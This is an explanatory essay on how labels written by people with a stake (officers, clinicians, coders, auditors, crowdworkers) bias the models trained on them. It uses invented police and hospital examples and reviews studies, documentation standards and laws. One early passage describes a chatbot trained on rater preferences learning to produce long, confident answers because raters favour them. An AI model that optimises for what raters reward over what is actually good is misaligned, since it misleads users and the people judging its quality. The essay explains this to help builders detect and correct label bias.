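# Training AI on labels written by people with a stake in what they say

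## Labels, their authors and what the authors stand to gain

In many applications, machine-learning systems learn from examples that each come with a recorded answer. Software that reads chest X-rays learns from past X-rays and doctors' diagnoses of them. Fraud detectors learn from accounts that auditors passed or questioned, and chatbots learn in part from people's choices of the better of two replies. The answer is the example's *label*, and the person, institution or program that wrote it is the label's *author*.

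Engineers often call labels "ground truth". *Bias in medical AI* points out that in a clinic, this truth is a subjective decision by a single care provider. The provider may also gain or lose by that decision, since a diagnosis can change what the hospital earns. A label author's *stake* is whatever the author gains or loses depending on what the label says. A stake can bias thousands of labels in the same direction, and a model trained on them learns that bias too.

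### What training does with a label

In supervised training, engineers collect cases, each with a description (an X-ray, the text of a complaint, the time and place of a police stop) and a label. The model, a formula with many adjustable numbers, takes in a description and outputs a probability for each possible label. A second formula, the loss, measures how far that output is from the recorded label, and training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the loss across the cases.

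Training measures the model's loss against the labels alone. Suppose a large group of cases look alike to the model, and authors wrote "yes" on a share *q* of them. If the model gives all of them the probability *p*, its average loss under the usual formula is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The model with the lowest loss therefore outputs the rate at which authors write "yes", even if the event occurs at a different rate.

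The *target* is the fact one wants the model to predict. A *proxy label* is a recorded label that stands in for a target nobody recorded, such as a re-arrest in place of a new crime or a manager's review in place of good work. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that algorithms often predict something other than what their builders want. In its example, a system that automates a radiologist predicts the diagnosis the radiologist makes in the moment, but its builders wanted the radiologist's considered judgement. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that every predictive model used to support decisions assumes some relationship between the proxy and the target, usually one that nobody wrote down.

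Engineers also train chatbots on *preference data*. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one as better. Engineers then train a *reward model* to score answers in a way that fits the raters' choices. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead for A means about an 88% chance that the rater prefers it. Finally, engineers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly.) The target is a good answer, but the label is the answer a rater picked. If raters favour long, confident answers because checking them takes unpaid time, the reward model will score length and confidence highly, and the chatbot will produce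 more of both.

### The event, what the author saw and what the author wrote

A label's author observes part of an event and then writes down part of what they observed.

Officers leave things out when they first write a report, even when they have no reason to hide them. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues put 11 volunteer officers through several scenarios and had each write a use-of-force report on one of them from memory. The officers then watched their own body-camera recordings and amended their reports as they saw fit. On average, each had made 2.63 minor errors and 5.4 moderate ones. The sample is small, but these were exercises with no complainant, so the errors look like ordinary failures of attention and memory.

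A stake usually has the most room to affect the label at the second step. In *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, a review of research on law-enforcement records, Trace (2002) retells a scene from sociologist John Van Maanen's fieldwork. An officer named Barnes handed his sergeant the paperwork on an incident. The sergeant advised him to state that he was kicked in the face before he entered the patrol wagon, since otherwise a brutality complaint was certain. The sergeant was satisfied after two rewrites. A model trained on the filed version learns from the third draft, though neither the event nor Barnes's memory of it need have changed since the first.

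Some kinds of record are easier for their authors to distort than others. Nancy Cochran, Andrew Gordon and Merton Krause, whose work Trace also covers, name two features that make distortion easier: categories that no physical check can confirm, and entries that the author may make or leave out. An entry such as "resisted arrest" has both features, while a temperature logged by a machine is fairly safe from distortion.

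### Four ways a label can depart from the event

A wrong label may come from a slip, an honest misjudgement, a different but defensible view, or the labeller's stake in what the label says. These causes call for different remedies, but people who clean data often lump them together as "noise".

A random slip, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong box, would probably not recur if the same person labelled the case again the next day. An honest misjudgement recurs, because the case is hard or the label's author lacks the training to read it. Honest misjudgements can also affect one group more than another. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites a study in which pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. An oximeter has no motive, so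 finding that errors fall mostly on one group is not enough to show that a label's author had one.

When annotators have a defensible difference of view, there may be no single right answer. Two careful people can disagree about whether "Whatever you say, boss" is offensive, and both stand by their answers a month later. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to separate this kind of disagreement from error in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a written reason for each label. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose was whose. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it, and as a legitimate reading if that annotator still accepted it.

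Such differences are common in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, which found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. These disagreements don't appear in many public datasets, which keep only one rater's choice or a single consensus.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use one statistical model to account for slips, misjudgements and differing views. In the model, an annotator's chance of writing the correct label depends on how hard the item is, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. A further term covers the annotator's own reading of the item. When they fitted the model to the VariErr data, they found variation from the items, the annotators and the occasion.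 Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, but that figure is partly circular because they measured ambiguity from the pattern of annotations.

These equations have no term for a stake, and none of the existing terms seems able to account for one. The term for stable tendencies would account for an annotator who always leans one way, but a stake varies from case to case. The same officer may write a full report when a bystander was filming and a thin one when the street was empty. Colleagues tend to share a stake, so adding more of them does not cancel out its effect as it would cancel out slips. Asking the same author twice also helps little, because an officer who left something out in March has the same reason to leave it out in May. The VariErr check depends on people being willing to disown a bad label, and a stake makes them less willing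 to do so.

An *incentive-shaped label* is a label that would have been different if its author's stake had been different. Such a label can be honest and true. A doctor whose clinic earns more for each recorded condition may look harder and find conditions that are really there. Fear of being caught out is also a stake, and it leads some people to write true labels.

### What four kinds of author gain or lose

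A hospital or health plan can earn more when a clinician records a more serious diagnosis, and lose money when the clinician leaves it out. A police officer who reports using force invites a review, a complaint or a lawsuit, but leaving it out risks worse consequences if somebody else can prove it. Companies usually pay their own auditors, so an auditor may lose the client over a harsh finding or end up in court over a lenient one. Content moderators typically have targets for speed and for agreement with a checker, so they may do better by quickly giving the answer the checker expects than by taking longer to get it right.

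US health programmes that adjust payments by recorded diagnoses accounted for more than $850 billion in 2021, according to *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas*, which sets out to design a formula that excludes "gameable" diagnoses. The stake can also belong to someone other than the person entering the data. *When data drive health* (Koopman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) traces how a clinic's records often depend on health insurers' requirements. Van Maanen and Brian Pentland, in work that Trace reviews, concluded that the impression made by a police report or an auditor's working paper generally matters more to the organisation's members than its technical information.

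### An invented police force

In an invented example, a police force has 10,000 encounters with the public, half of them in front of witnesses. Officers use force in 1,000 of the encounters with witnesses and 1,000 of those without. The officer files a report after every encounter, and the label is whether the report mentions force.

The *reporting rate* is how often the author records a fact when it is present, and the *false-report rate* is how often the author records it when it is absent. The officers in this example never report force that did not happen, but when there are no witnesses they report only half of the force they use.

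| | Witnesses | No witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Encounters with force | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True rate of force | 20% | 20% |
| Reporting rate | 95% | 50% |
| False-report rate | 0% | 0% |
| Reports that mention force | 950 | 500 |
| Rate of force in the labels | 19% | 10% |

The last row gives the rate of force in the labels, which is the true rate times the reporting rate, plus the rate of encounters without force times the false-report rate. Without witnesses, that is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.10. A model with the presence of witnesses as an input will learn to predict 19% with witnesses and 10% without. Anyone who treats its output as the true rate will conclude that officers use force almost twice as often when people are watching.

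The labels are 94.5% accurate, with 550 of the 10,000 wrong, which is good by the usual measures. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that labels more than 90% accurate can still bias the analysis built on them. The errors here matter because they are more common in encounters without witnesses, where 90% of labels match the event, compared with 99% in encounters with witnesses. Li and colleagues define label bias as this kind of difference, in which the label matches the target more often in one group than in another.

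Trace summarises a study by the sociologist Albert Meehan of a suburban American town whose residents pressed the police not to arrest their children. Officers switched to informal cards that stayed inside the department. Meehan found that towns with apparently equal levels of juvenile misbehaviour could have very different official rates of juvenile crime.

### More data, same wrong figure

The natural response to a doubtful estimate is to collect more cases. For the encounters without witnesses, this is what the usual 95% confidence interval does as the labels pile up:

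| Encounters without witnesses | Interval from the labels | Distance to the true 20%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 2.4 |
| 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% | 7.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.2% to 10.8% | 24 |
| 500,000 | 9.9% to 10.1% | 236 |

The interval narrows around 10%, but it excludes the true value from the first row on. Survey statisticians call this effect the Big Data Paradox, which Xiao-Li Meng summarized in 2018: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021, with a very small margin of error. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed close to the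 official count. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that in a 2024 US election poll, states with bigger samples had bigger errors on Trump's vote share.

The error in those surveys came from who answered, whereas the error in the police labels comes from what the officer wrote, but the same calculation applies to both. Bradley and colleagues calculated how large a simple random sample would have to be to match the accuracy of the biased survey. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, the answer was fewer than 10 people. For the invented police force, it is 16. This means that 5,000 of the officers' own reports, or even half a million, would estimate how often they use force without witnesses about as accurately as 16 randomly chosen encounters with honest labels.

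Collecting more labels can also widen the gap in a model's accuracy between groups. Li and colleagues took US census records that label people by whether they earn over $50,000, and simulated a different target by relabelling some lower-earning women as positive until women were positive as often as men. They then let an algorithm designed to improve fairness choose up to 200 further cases to label. As labels were added, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the simulated target. A second experiment, on tweets, had the same result for African American English, but the researchers had deliberately used the labeller most biased against that dialect for each tweet. None of the labellers in either experiment had a known stake. The experiments show that this effect can occur, but not how often it does.

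Random error behaves differently. Keep the number of wrong labels in the invented force at 550 and change only where they fall:

| Source of the 550 wrong labels | Rate in labels, witnesses | Rate in labels, no witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stake, as in the example | 19% | 10% |
| Forgetting, equally likely in both halves | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Slips spread evenly over both halves, as many invented uses of force as missed ones | 20% | 20% |

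Honest mistakes leave the overall rate correct only if they happen to cancel out. If officers sometimes forget to report using force, the figure will be too low, and more data will not raise it. But they forget equally often in both halves of the data, encounters with witnesses and those without, so the comparison between the halves is still right, and a single reporting rate, if it can be found, is enough to correct both figures. When officers have a stake in what they report, each half has its own reporting rate, and the reports contain neither. A department whose officers reported every use of force, and used it in 19% of encounters with witnesses and 10% of those without, would file exactly the same numbers.

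## Tracing who wrote each label and what depended on it

You can't tell from the labels alone whether a police force uses less force or under-reports it. That takes outside evidence, and the first thing to check is each label's *provenance*: who wrote it, when, from what evidence, for whom, and what the writer stood to gain or lose.

Researchers who build detectors for Instagram advertisements often use influencers' own disclosure tags, such as #ad, as labels. Influencers should tag paid posts, but they may prefer a paid post to pass for a personal recommendation. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) had four annotators label 1,283 posts. The annotators judged 654 of them to be sponsored, and about 92% of those carried no tag. Of the untagged advertisements, a simple text classifier trained on the tags caught 29%, and a neural network trained on them caught 11%. GPT-3.5,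 which worked from written instructions and a few examples instead of the tags, caught 89%. Anyone who had checked who writes the tags would have expected a large gap, but these figures are rough because the annotators agreed only moderately with each other and GPT-3.5 was instructed to lean towards "sponsored" when in doubt.

### Listing every hand

The first step is to list everyone who handled the label between the event and the dataset, typically an observer, someone who writes a note, someone who turns the note into a code, a supervisor and a data vendor. Working backwards from the finished column is easiest. The script that built the column shows which table the values came from, and the software behind that table often keeps a log of who changed an entry and when. Manuals and staff can fill in much of the rest. Twenty or so individual records are also worth tracing all the way back,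 because a manual only describes how people are meant to do the work.

Then there are five questions to answer about each hand:

1. What evidence did this person have: the event itself, a recording, or only somebody else's note?
2. When did they write, and what had happened by then?
3. Who did they expect to read it?
4. What would they have gained or lost if the label had said something else?
5. Who changed it afterwards, and does the earlier version survive?

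The person who signed a record may have had less evidence for it than the signature suggests. More than half of the text in clinical records may repeat earlier entries about the same patient, according to ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a research review by a policy office in the US health department. A doctor who pastes in last month's diagnosis has signed a label without examining the patient for it. ASPE also lists care, communication between clinicians, billing and audit among the purposes of a clinical note, and the best wording for one purpose may not be the best for another.

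A record of the author's pay is not enough to answer the fourth question. Someone who earns a flat $15 an hour gains nothing by choosing one label over another, but someone who loses the day's pay when their labels differ from a checker's has a stake in every label.

### One diagnosis code, from bedside to dataset

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman goes into hospital with pneumonia. Her insurer pays the hospital $8,000 for the stay, or $12,000 if the claim includes acute respiratory failure, meaning her lungs cannot keep her blood oxygen at a safe level. A year later, her stay is one row in a training set, with a 1 in the column "respiratory failure".

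| Hand | Evidence seen | When | Written for | What depended on it | Later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The patient; an oxygen reading of 89% | Day 1, at the bedside | Ward staff | Blame if she got worse unnoticed | None |
| Doctor, first note | The patient and the reading | Day 1, after the ward round | Colleagues, later the insurer | Liability for a missed illness | Addendum on day 4 |
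| Documentation specialist | The notes only | Day 3 | The doctor | A target for diagnoses added | None; the query sits in a separate system |
| Doctor, addendum | The query and the first note | Day 4, with the patient better | The coder and the insurer | $4,000 for the hospital; reminders until the doctor replies | None |
| Coder | The whole record | Day 7, after discharge | The insurer | Targets for speed and for passing audits | None |
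| Coding supervisor | The code and the addendum | Day 8 | The insurer and its auditors | $4,000 for the hospital, or repayment if an audit goes badly | None |
| Data vendor | The billing table only | A year later | Buyers of the dataset | The same fee whatever the code | Turned the code into a 1; dropped dates and names |

The doctor first wrote "low oxygen, started on two litres". The documentation specialist, whose job is to find conditions implied but not named in the notes, asked whether the low oxygen amounted to respiratory failure. The doctor first used that term in the reply. A reading of 89% is close to the usual cut-off, so a careful doctor could decide either way, and the label may well be true. But the 1 is an incentive-shaped label, because if the hospital had earned the same with or without the diagnosis, probably nobody would have sent the query and the column would hold a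 0.

A team that buys this dataset to predict respiratory failure from first-day readings will partly be predicting which patients the specialists ask about. A patient with the same reading at a hospital without such specialists would probably get a 0. The vendor's script enters a 0 wherever it finds no code, so a 0 does not mean that a doctor considered respiratory failure and ruled it out.

The table describes how the hospital usually works, but another patient's insurer might pay the same amount with or without the extra diagnosis. Each record therefore has to include some of its own history, such as a code number for the author, the time of writing, the insurer, and whether a query came first. In the invented police force, the equivalent would be whether anyone witnessed the encounter. In *Data Bias Management*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023) propose something similar, which is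 to store who labelled each item and what their background is. In their main example, annotators who voted Republican rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than annotators who voted Democrat did. A field for the stake would be a small addition to their scheme, but someone would have to fill it in case by case instead of copying it from the annotator's profile.

### What dataset documentation asks for

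Most people who train on a dataset did not collect it, so they depend on its documentation. The best-known format is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its questions for the dataset's creators cover who funded the dataset and on whose behalf they made it, whether they observed the data directly or relied on what people reported, and what they paid the people who collected it. Gebru and colleagues wanted the funding questions to reveal financial interests, but those are the interests of the people who built the dataset. For the hospital data, a creator could answer every question about funding and pay by describing the vendor and its fee, without mentioning the $4,000. Gebru and colleagues also state that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance.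 Even so, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a datasheet as the condition for admitting any training dataset to an organisation's registry.

Data statements are a similar format for collections of text and speech. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the third version, which has 17 sections, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. One section, "Annotator Demographic", covers annotators, but no heading mentions a stake. The definitions also make some label authors easy to overlook. An annotator is someone who assigns annotations to language data, whereas *found data* is text that people wrote for their own purposes and somebody later collected. A police report is therefore found data and the officer is a "language user", even when the label comes from the officer's decision to mention force. The guide's general rule of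 saying explicitly where information is missing and documenting the rest anyway is useful for any label history.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to asking about labellers' stake in their labels. It lists 25 questions for creators of datasets labelled by crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay on online platforms. It cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had not been paid for it, and it describes workers who, when a task is ambiguous, try to judge it as the client would. Those workers have a stake in what their labels say. Yet only one of the 25 questions covers pay, and none covers what led to a rejection. Creators could mention the rejection rule when answering the question about how they assessed quality, but they don't have to.

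Researchers often leave out much simpler facts, such as who the labellers were. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), Geiger, Cope and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 papers from about 26,000 on machine learning, published between 2013 and 2018 in fields from medicine to the humanities. At least four people independently checked each paper for up to 15 pieces of information, then the team resolved disagreements by discussion. Researchers had trained a new classifier in 141 of the papers, and in 45 of those they appeared to have collected new human labels. Nineteen of the 45 contained no information about who the labellers were, and 31 had none about how, or whether, they were compensated. An earlier study led by Geiger, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), covered papers that used Twitter data. About three quarters of those with new labels gave some information about the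 labellers, but none gave crowdworkers' pay.

These counts probably miss many of the labels with the largest stakes. In another 58 of the 141 papers, the researchers only reused existing human judgements. Geiger and colleagues did not check whether those papers named the labellers, because they assumed readers could look up the original source. That is reasonable for a public benchmark, but diagnoses taken from a hospital's files may have no published source. In some medical papers, the researchers used such diagnoses as labels without stating that a person had made them.

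*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a newer count of research on language technology, found better reporting. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model matched a checked human reading about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human readers matched each other. The share of tasks with no information about pay fell from 62.5% in 2018–2021 to 36.7% in 2022–2025. Reporting was weaker where people had rated model output than where they had built datasets. The 26 kinds of information counted included whether annotators were paid and at what rate, but not what their pay depended on, so a paper could report all 26 without disclosing the annotators' stake in their labels.

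### When software writes the first draft

Software now drafts many of these records. An *ambient scribe* records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician must check. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians who use AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. ASPE describes newer scribes that also search the patient's history for possible diagnoses and suggest codes. In the invented hospital, such a scribe could raise respiratory failure as a possible diagnosis before the doctor wrote anything. Other programs can read the finished record and assign the codes, which would replace the coder.

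When a program writes a diagnosis, the hospital that buys the program and chooses its settings may gain from that diagnosis, and so may a vendor that wants to keep the hospital's business. GAO warns that scribes could increase health spending if they capture more diagnoses. A label history should therefore give the program its own row, with its name and version, who configured it, and what they stood to gain.

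The evidence also changes, because a scribe that works from sound misses whatever the clinician saw or felt and did not mention. ASPE notes that clinicians can avoid this by describing their findings aloud, though they may not want to say some things in front of the patient. The draft therefore depends partly on what someone chose to say during the recording. GAO adds that some tools may not store the recording or the transcript, which limits anyone's ability to check the note later. If the draft isn't kept either, nobody can tell whether the clinician wrote a given sentence or left it in from the draft.

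Police forces are going through a similar change. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, uses the camera's audio to write a draft report for the officer to edit. Axon advertises that it halves the time a report takes, and some short-staffed departments in Michigan have adopted it, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to keep it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that it did not save time. The time saved is itself a stake, because an officer who checks every sentence against the recording loses the minutes the software was meant to save.

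In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television. The department kept using AI and added more review. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog essay, argues that this is the safest kind of error, since nobody could miss it. If a draft said that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he only reached "toward" it, the error would be much harder to catch and could help justify a shooting.

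Officers also have more reason to correct errors that make them look worse than errors that make them look better. Suppose a drafting program makes 100 errors of each kind across a year's reports. If officers correct 90 of the unflattering errors and 50 of the flattering ones, the filed reports still contain 10 unflattering errors and 50 flattering ones. The uneven corrections have turned a balanced set of errors into one that favours the officers by five to one.

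Checking whether this happens would require comparing the drafts with the filed reports. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft after the officer moved the text into a report. Only the filed version remained, with no record of which words came from the software.

### Legal duties on the origin of a label

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police departments to keep the first AI draft of any official report written wholly or partly with AI. They must keep it for as long as they keep the report, along with a log of who used the AI program and which recordings it worked from. The report must disclose that AI was used and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are correct.

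Much of the label history should therefore exist for a California report, including the recording, the first version and the name of the person responsible. Comparing the first version with the filed text shows the net effect of the edits. The log need not include why the officer made a change or what the officer stood to lose without it. The duty to keep these records falls on the police department, and a company that later turns thousands of reports into a training set could easily omit the drafts, as the vendor in the hospital example omitted the dates and names. A buyer therefore has to ask for the drafts.

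Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing and medicine, to have procedures for managing their training and test data. These must cover where the data came from, how the companies labelled and cleaned it, what they assume it measures, and what biases it may contain. For personal data, the procedures must also cover the original purpose of collection, which is especially relevant to diagnosis codes because they may have been recorded to get a bill paid. The article does not mention the label author's pay or liability, although a serious search for bias would often have to consider both.

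Article 10 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. A builder who wants label histories from a supplier should check which date is in force, but can require them in the purchase contract without waiting for that date.

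## Deciding what fact the model should predict

If you know who wrote a label and why, you can often see that it records a different fact from the one the model's users will ask about. Before training, someone has to decide which fact the model should predict.

A label can stand for an event, a judgement against a standard, or an official act:

| | Police stop | Hospital stay | Company audit |
|---|---|---|---|
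| Event | The driver had a weapon | The patient's blood oxygen fell to 89% | The company booked a sale that never happened |
| Judgement | The officer's suspicion was reasonable | The low oxygen amounted to respiratory failure | The accounts give a fair picture |
| Official act | The officer made an arrest | The hospital billed for respiratory failure | The auditor signed a clean opinion |

A search, a recording or a measurement can settle whether an event happened. Settling a judgement takes the facts known at the time, the relevant standard, and someone qualified to apply it, such as a judge who rereads an officer's account of a stop. Labels that record official acts are the easiest to collect and check, because those acts usually leave an entry in a log.

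A label can accurately record what someone wrote and still mislead about what happened. In the invented police force, all 10,000 labels match what officers wrote, so comparing the dataset with the files would reveal no errors, but 550 of the labels are wrong about the use of force.

Real records of police acts have the same weakness. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite a study of Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a higher share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. They also cite a study in which the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after researchers adjusted for actual speeding, estimated from mobile phone movements.

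An official act, such as assigning a billing code, is a fine target for a hospital that wants to forecast its income. Problems start when people read the forecast as a statement about patients. This is a risk with any medical alarm trained on billing codes, as the Epic sepsis model partly was. It helps to write the target as a full sentence that doesn't use the data column's name, and to state what evidence would prove that sentence false.

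### Five ways a proxy can miss the target

Guerdan and colleagues divide the building of a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose recorded data to stand in for the target. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the stand-in. Testing the model on cases held back from training checks only the prediction step, because the held-back cases carry the same proxy. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias that such a test can miss:

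| Source | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the target | Annotators' ratings stand in for how toxic a comment is |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Tutoring helps a student pass who would have failed |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts see re-arrests only among defendants they released |
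| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the data under-represent some groups | A model predicts re-arrest less well for groups that courts often denied bail |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acts on a detail heard in a phone call |

Intervention effects are easy to overlook because every label may be true. When struggling students pass after tutoring, a model trained on their school records learns that students like them are at low risk. A school that relies on the model may then withdraw tutoring from the students who gained most from it.

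When the decision cannot change the fact, as when annotators rate old comments, only measurement error applies. A stake most directly affects measurement error, through what the labeler writes. It can also affect selective labels, because an officer who chooses which drivers to search also decides which drivers will ever have a label for whether they carried a weapon.

One quick check is the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. You imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still worry you. For the invented police force, such a model would correctly predict which reports will mention force, but it would still miss 550 uses of force.

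Another check is to train a model on one proxy and test it on several others that should reflect the same target. This is convincing only if different people wrote the proxies. An officer who leaves force out of the main report will probably leave it out of the use-of-force form too, so the two would agree. Hospital records of injuries would be a better comparison.

### Correcting a label or replacing it

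A team that knows its proxy is poor can correct it or replace it. Correcting means keeping the column and estimating how far it differs from the target. If someone establishes that officers report half of the force they use without witnesses, the 10% in the labels becomes 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. This keeps every case and the original question, but the result is accurate only if the reporting rate is. If the team mistakenly used a rate of 40%, the corrected figure would be 25%.

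Replacing the labels means training on a different record, preferably one written by someone with less at stake. This doesn't require a reporting rate, but the new record may cover fewer cases or measure something slightly different. Replacement is a good option when a better record already exists for most cases, while correction makes more sense when nobody recorded the target but someone can check a sample.

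In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a cost label is replaced with one closer to illness. US health systems used the algorithm to find the patients with the greatest health needs and give them extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. But the developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. A patient's cost is a total of bills, so the label recorded official acts. The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

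The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap in illness arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system.

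Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the label. The results are for the 3% of patients each model scored highest:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
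| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group but made its cost forecasts worse. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing only the label, to one that combined health and cost, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

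Teams can compare candidate labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the least biased label in health-cost data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

A team that included two of the same researchers replaced a judgement, the grade from 0 to 4 that radiologists give arthritis of the knee. The grading scale was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or it comes from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

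The team trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, with the radiologists' grades as a secondary training signal. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced that gap by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%. So the X-rays contained signs of pain that the radiologists' grades did not capture.

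The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team could not tell which features of the knee the network used. The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. On average, networks trained on a diverse set of patients reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did. A network trained on the same number of X-rays, but none from Black patients, reduced it only 2.3 times as much as the grade did.

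### What the new author stands to gain

Both of these new labels still depend on people with a stake in them. The count of chronic illnesses came from diagnoses, which clinicians record and which often affect payment. The count probably also understates illness among people who seldom see a doctor. Laboratory results and vital signs gave Obermeyer and colleagues a partial safeguard, since a blood test is harder to slant than a diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

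The patients with knee pain were answering a research survey, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate. They would have a reason if the same answers decided who got surgery or disability benefits. Training the network only on X-rays would still give some protection, because it could learn the exaggeration only if the exaggeration correlated with something visible in the image.

Insurers also have a stake in diagnoses, and they can gain by either removing or adding them. The invented hospital's insurer saves $4,000 by rejecting a diagnosis of respiratory failure. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover patients and pays more for sicker ones, so an insurer gains by adding diagnoses. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that this practice, known as *upcoding*, would cost the government $40 billion in 2025.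 The same insurer could therefore want a diagnosis left off the hospital's claim but included in its own report to the government, so any replacement label needs its own label history.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

A developer can reduce the author's influence by training the model on what happened later, such as whether a search turned up a weapon or a released defendant missed a court date. These outcomes are harder to distort than an opinion. Their main drawback is *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome is known only for cases where someone chose to act.

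Suppose 1,000 drivers look identical in the data. Officers search 200 of them because of something the data don't include, such as a bulge under a jacket, and find weapons on 60. A model trained on those searches would predict a 30% chance that any of these drivers has a weapon. If 16 of the other 800 drivers also had weapons, the true rate among all 1,000 is 7.6%. But nobody searched those 800, so the data are consistent with any true rate from 6% to 86%.

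In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), users want to know P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for a person with recorded features X. But the model learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the same chance given that someone decided to act (D = 1). More searches of the same kind would not remove the difference between the two.

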